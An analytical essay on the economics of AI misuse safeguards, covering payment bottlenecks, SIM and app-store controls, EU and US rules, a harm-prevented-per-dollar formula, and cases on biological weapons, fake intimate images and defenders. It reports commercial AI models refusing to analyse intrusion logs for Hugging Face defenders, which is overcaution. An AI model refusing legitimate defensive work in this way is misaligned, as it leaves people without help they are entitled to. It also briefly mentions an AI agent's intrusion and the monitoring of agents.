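Refusals also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion by an AI agent and asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Attackers and defenders can both switch to an open-weight model, but a defender in the middle of an incident may have less time to do it.

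### Banks, phone numbers and app stores

Controls can add far more to attackers' costs at stages that AI has not made cheap than at those it has. In the earlier marketplace scam, each payment costs the attacker half a cent for conversation and $7 for the seller's forged identity. If AI companies made conversation ten times as expensive, they would add 4.5 cents per payment. If the marketplace closed the account after five payments instead of ten, it would add $7 per payment, because each forged identity would bring in half as many.

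Blocking payments is even more effective. Suppose an automated phone scam spends 10 cents per call, persuades 2 percent of the people it calls and takes $200 from each victim. A bank that blocks 30 percent of the payments costs the scammer an average of $60 per victim. An AI company would have to raise the price of a call from 10 cents to $1.30 to cost the scammer as much, and the scammer would switch to other software or human callers long before the price got that high.

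The best evidence that payments can be a bottleneck predates generative AI. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected three months of spam, traced the web addresses and servers behind it, and bought goods from the sites to see which banks handled the money. A handful of banks processed payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software. A spammer could replace a blocked web address cheaply and almost at once, but arranging card payments through a new bank could take days or weeks. A follow-up by McCoy and colleagues, *Priceless* (2012), found that well-targeted complaints to the card networks could badly disrupt this trade.

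Spammers needed merchant accounts because they sold goods by card. Many of today's scammers persuade victims to send a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, so the equivalent bottleneck is the money mule's account. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for mules among its customers. Banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while they investigate.

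The early results are mixed. In the first half of 2025, the number of such frauds fell by 8 percent from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12 percent to £257.5 million, according to the industry body UK Finance. The average loss per case rose by about 22 percent, which may mean that scammers moved to larger thefts, but we can't tell from these totals how much of the change is due to the new rules. Delays also help only if someone raises the alarm in time, as in the Singapore case.

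A country's SIM controls do less to stop attackers who can use numbers from other countries. At the prices given earlier, a thousand verifications would cost $4,930 in Japan, which requires ID from SIM buyers, and $260 in the United States. The higher Japanese price matters only to someone who needs Japanese numbers. Where users can't see which country a number comes from, a propagandist can target Japanese voters with a thousand Russian numbers for $80. Unless many countries adopt SIM controls, they should therefore protect users of WhatsApp, which displays phone numbers, better than users of Facebook, which doesn't.

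App stores can remove a whole product, along with the developer account behind it. The dating studio evidently took this threat seriously, because it tried to deceive the stores' reviewers. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities. Under Musser's assumptions, replacing a banned account takes at most a couple of hours, but a removed app also loses its users and reviews. The studio would have to advertise for new users even if it switched to another model.

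## Should safeguards be ranked by cost, realism or expected harm?

Lawmakers and AI companies already treat some kinds of misuse as more urgent than others. Some of their rules apply to output that looks real, some to particular content, such as sexual images, and some to models with particular capabilities, but hardly any depend on how much an attack costs.

### What current rules target

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake mainly by how real it seems. The term covers AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission counts an invented person as "existing" if that person could plausibly exist. The Commission adds that photorealism "alone is not determinative",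 because the context and likely audience also matter.

The Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognise it. Organisations that publish deep fakes must label them visibly. They must also visibly label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global turnover, but companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*.

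The mark can be a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound, or a signed record of the file's origin, as in the C2PA industry standard. A screenshot doesn't include the signed record, but it may preserve a watermark. China has required both visible labels and embedded marks since September 2025.

Visible labels depend on honest publishers, and a scammer impersonating a chief executive won't add one. A mark that the AI company adds automatically doesn't need the scammer's cooperation, but someone who runs an open-weight model may be able to switch it off. The EU's labelling duty also exempts purely personal use, so it probably doesn't apply to most pupils who make fake pictures of classmates.

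The US Take It Down Act targets content. Since May 2025, it has been a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Since 19 May 2026, the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, has also enforced a requirement that platforms remove such images, and any exact copies they know about, within 48 hours of a valid request from a victim (FTC, 2026). The FTC has warned 12 nudify companies that they appear to be breaking the law because they give victims no way to request removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. But a company could meet the removal requirement and still sell the tool.

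Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned the supply of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not apply to cartoonish depictions, or to realistic pictures of adults that leave intimate parts covered. Many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January would therefore probably be legal under it.

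AI companies' safety frameworks start from what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous skill needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The table also draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and *Frontier Governance Framework*.

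| Threshold | What counts | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Attacker's skill |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Replacing one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, for a team with millions of dollars | Skill the model supplies |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replacing all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Cost or speed |
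| OpenAI: Critical hacking ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Skill and scale |
| OpenAI: severe harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Harm |

Cost is a criterion only in the threshold for automated research, which isn't about misuse. OpenAI's severe-harm threshold is based directly on harm, but only harm from a single incident. AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled nearly $1 billion across more than 22,000 complaints, and fraud could grow several times larger without any one case crossing that threshold. These frameworks leave that gap, though OpenAI and Anthropic do act against ordinary fraud under other policies.

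Murray and colleagues object to capability thresholds in general because such thresholds don't measure risk. A company that adds a safeguard after a model passes a test can't tell how much risk the safeguard removes, or whether it is enough. They argue that regulators could agree more easily on limits for expected harm.

### What cost and realism leave out

The best argument for ranking by cost is that prices are available early. Anyone could work out from price lists that automated conversation had become cheap, long before complaint data could show more fraud. Cost also tracks the volume of attacks, since cheaper attempts make more people worth attacking. Among organised crimes, ranking by cost puts agents and automated conversation, which replace a lot of labour, above fake video, which is more conspicuous but rarely a large expense.

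But uplift per dollar is a ratio, so it doesn't reflect how much harm there was to begin with. AI's uplift is about 9 for fake receipts and, by the earlier estimate, 2.4 for intrusions. Suppose a country loses $10 million a year to fake receipts and $1 billion to intrusions, and criminals keep spending the same amount on each. AI would then add $1.4 billion of damage from intrusions but only $80 million of receipt fraud.

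Realism matters because realistic fakes reduce trust in genuine recordings, a harm that costs don't capture. It also matters wherever quality decides whether an attack works, such as at identity checks. But a working exploit has no realism to measure, and an obviously fake nude can still humiliate its subject. Ranking by realism would put a flawless picture of an imaginary beach above a clumsy chatbot used to steal people's savings.

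### Harm prevented per dollar

Cost and realism are more useful as inputs to an estimate of harm. A safeguard's priority can then be calculated as

H × r × (1 − d) / K.

H is the harm that the AI capability adds in a year, and r is the share of it that the safeguard blocks. d is the share of the blocked harm that comes back because some attackers will switch to another tool or method. K is the yearly cost of the safeguard, including the cost to legitimate users. If H is in dollars, the result is the dollars of harm prevented for each dollar spent.

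This example compares two safeguards against the same harm. Suppose automated conversation adds $500 million a year to a country's fraud losses. One AI company could screen the conversations on its service. If scammers hold 30 percent of their conversations there and the screening stops half of them, r, the share of losses blocked, is 15 percent. Open-weight models can run these conversations almost as well, so assume that 90 percent of the blocked fraud returns. Banks could instead hold suspicious payments. Assume that this blocks 20 percent of the losses, and that scammers recover 40 percent of the blocked money by switching to cryptocurrency.

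| | AI company screens conversations | Banks hold suspicious payments |
|---|---|---|
| Harm added by AI (H) | $500 million | $500 million |
| Share blocked (r) | 15% | 20% |
| Share that comes back (d) | 90% | 40% |
| Harm prevented | $7.5 million | $60 million |
| Cost (K) | $20 million | $30 million |
| Harm prevented per dollar | $0.38 | $2.00 |

Screening costs $5 million in computing and $15 million in trouble for customers it wrongly blocks. The banks spend $10 million on staff and delay two million honest payments, and each delay costs the customer $10.

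On these invented figures the bank holds are worth having and the screening isn't, but that result depends heavily on displacement. If only 47 percent of the blocked fraud came back, the screening would do as well as the holds. The comparison also understates the benefit of the holds, because H includes only the fraud that AI adds. If the holds worked equally well on another $2 billion of ordinary fraud at no extra cost, they would prevent $10 of harm per dollar.

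Monitoring by AI companies looks better when attackers have no close substitute for the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. If monitoring customers' agents added the same overhead, it would add 86 cents to the $4.32 frontier task priced earlier. If one task in 10,000 is part of an attack, the company would spend $8,640 on monitoring per malicious task. If monitoring stops 80 percent of malicious tasks and half of the blocked attackers succeed with another model, it breaks even when the average malicious task would have done $21,600 of harm. At IBM's average of $4.99 million per breach, one breach for every 230 malicious tasks would be enough to reach that average.

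H is the hardest part to estimate. The experts whom Murray and colleagues consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and H depends on several such quantities. The rule can therefore distinguish a safeguard that scores 2 from one that scores 0.02, but probably not from one that scores 1. Scores for different safeguards also can't simply be added. If two safeguards each independently block half of the same harm, together they block 75 percent, so adding the second prevents only half as much harm as adding the first.

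### Biological weapons

Cost is a poor basis for ranking safeguards against biological weapons. Attacks are very rare, but a successful one could be catastrophic, and laboratory skill has probably been a bigger obstacle than money. Cheaper answers to biology questions do little for someone who can't do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI can make up for that lack of skill. In this randomised trial, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of the tasks. This is better evidence than a written test because the novices had to do the work by hand.

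But a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose 10 percent of novices would succeed without AI and 20 percent with it. A trial with about 76 people in each of two groups would fail to detect that doubling about six times in ten. The models it tested are also out of date, and the trial did not test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

Anthropic has become less confident about that last group. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that the company's 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. In September 2026 the company said it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, though it had already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the lower threshold.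 In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The priority rule gives unstable answers for engineered pandemics. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of one by one in 100,000, and the pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. H is then $100 million a year. A safeguard that blocks half of the added risk, loses a fifth of that to displacement and costs $50 million in delayed research scores 0.8, so it isn't worth having. If AI raises the chance by one in 10,000 instead, the same safeguard scores 8. We don't have the evidence to tell which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth.

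Averages are also misleading for disasters on this scale. Under the rule, a one in 100,000 chance of losing $10 trillion counts as no worse than a certain loss of $100 million, which a large country could absorb. That is a good reason to keep skill-based thresholds for biological weapons, and to use the rule only to choose among safeguards once a model has crossed a threshold.

The burden on legitimate users still matters. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project involved changes to how easily the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic accepts that such research could lead to better vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic's policy allows trusted users exemptions from some of its filters. These exemptions lower K, but they also give an attacker a reason to pose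 as a trusted researcher or steal one's account.

### Intimate images

Fake intimate images can do grave harm without anyone losing money. In the regulation that bans nudify tools, EU lawmakers call such images sexual violence and cite lasting psychological harm to victims. The dollar losses are very small, as the FBI's sextortion figures showed, so this abuse might rank below expense fraud if H had to be measured in dollars.

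Counting victims avoids having to put an exact price on humiliation. Suppose fake nudes target 100,000 people a year in one country. A ban on nudify tools blocks half of the cases, but 40 percent of the blocked abusers find another tool, so the ban spares 30,000 people. If it costs $30 million a year, that is $1,000 per person. Legislators still have to decide whether sparing someone this harm is worth $1,000.

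Victims also need images removed, but removal within 48 hours is a weak substitute for preventing the images. If a whole class has seen a picture by the evening, taking it down two days later may keep strangers from finding it but can't undo the humiliation at school. The US duty to remove copies covers only known identical ones, so the victim may have to make another request if someone crops the picture. Removal does have an advantage over a ban on tools, because it works no matter which tool the abuser used.

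Other harms need their own units. The people who impersonated an Iranian activist may have taken no money, but they put his contacts at risk. The number of people exposed would be a better measure of that operation's harm than its budget or audience.

### Defenders use cheap AI too

A safeguard that makes AI more expensive or less capable for attackers may do the same for defenders, and K should include that loss. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. A sound economic argument supports part of this claim, though OpenAI would benefit if governments and companies bought more AI for defence.

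In the smart-contract experiment described earlier, checking one contract cost $1.22. The two flaws that GPT-5 found would have lost the contracts' owners about $1.30 per contract checked, so the checks were barely worthwhile for attackers or defenders. If the price fell 13-fold, a check would cost about nine cents and could save an owner $1.30 on average. The owner can also check the contract before it holds any money to steal.

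Using a model to screen messages for fraud is also cheap. GPT-6 Luna would cost a little over $30 per million messages if each message and its instructions came to 300 tokens and the model gave a one-word verdict. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a scam, and the model catches 90 percent of scams but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest messages. Out of a million messages, it would catch 900 scams and flag 9,990 honest messages. If a reviewer earning $15 an hour spent a minute on each flagged message, the review would cost about $2,700, more than 80 times as much as the model.

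Cheaper AI therefore shifts the bottleneck for defenders much as it does for attackers. A bank still needs staff to decide which payments to stop, and a company that finds 100 flaws in a day may take weeks to fix them, during which an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws. Restrictions on hacking help can lengthen this delay, as they did when commercial models refused to analyse the Hugging Face intrusion. AI companies could avoid much of the added delay by vetting defenders and giving them access before an incident.
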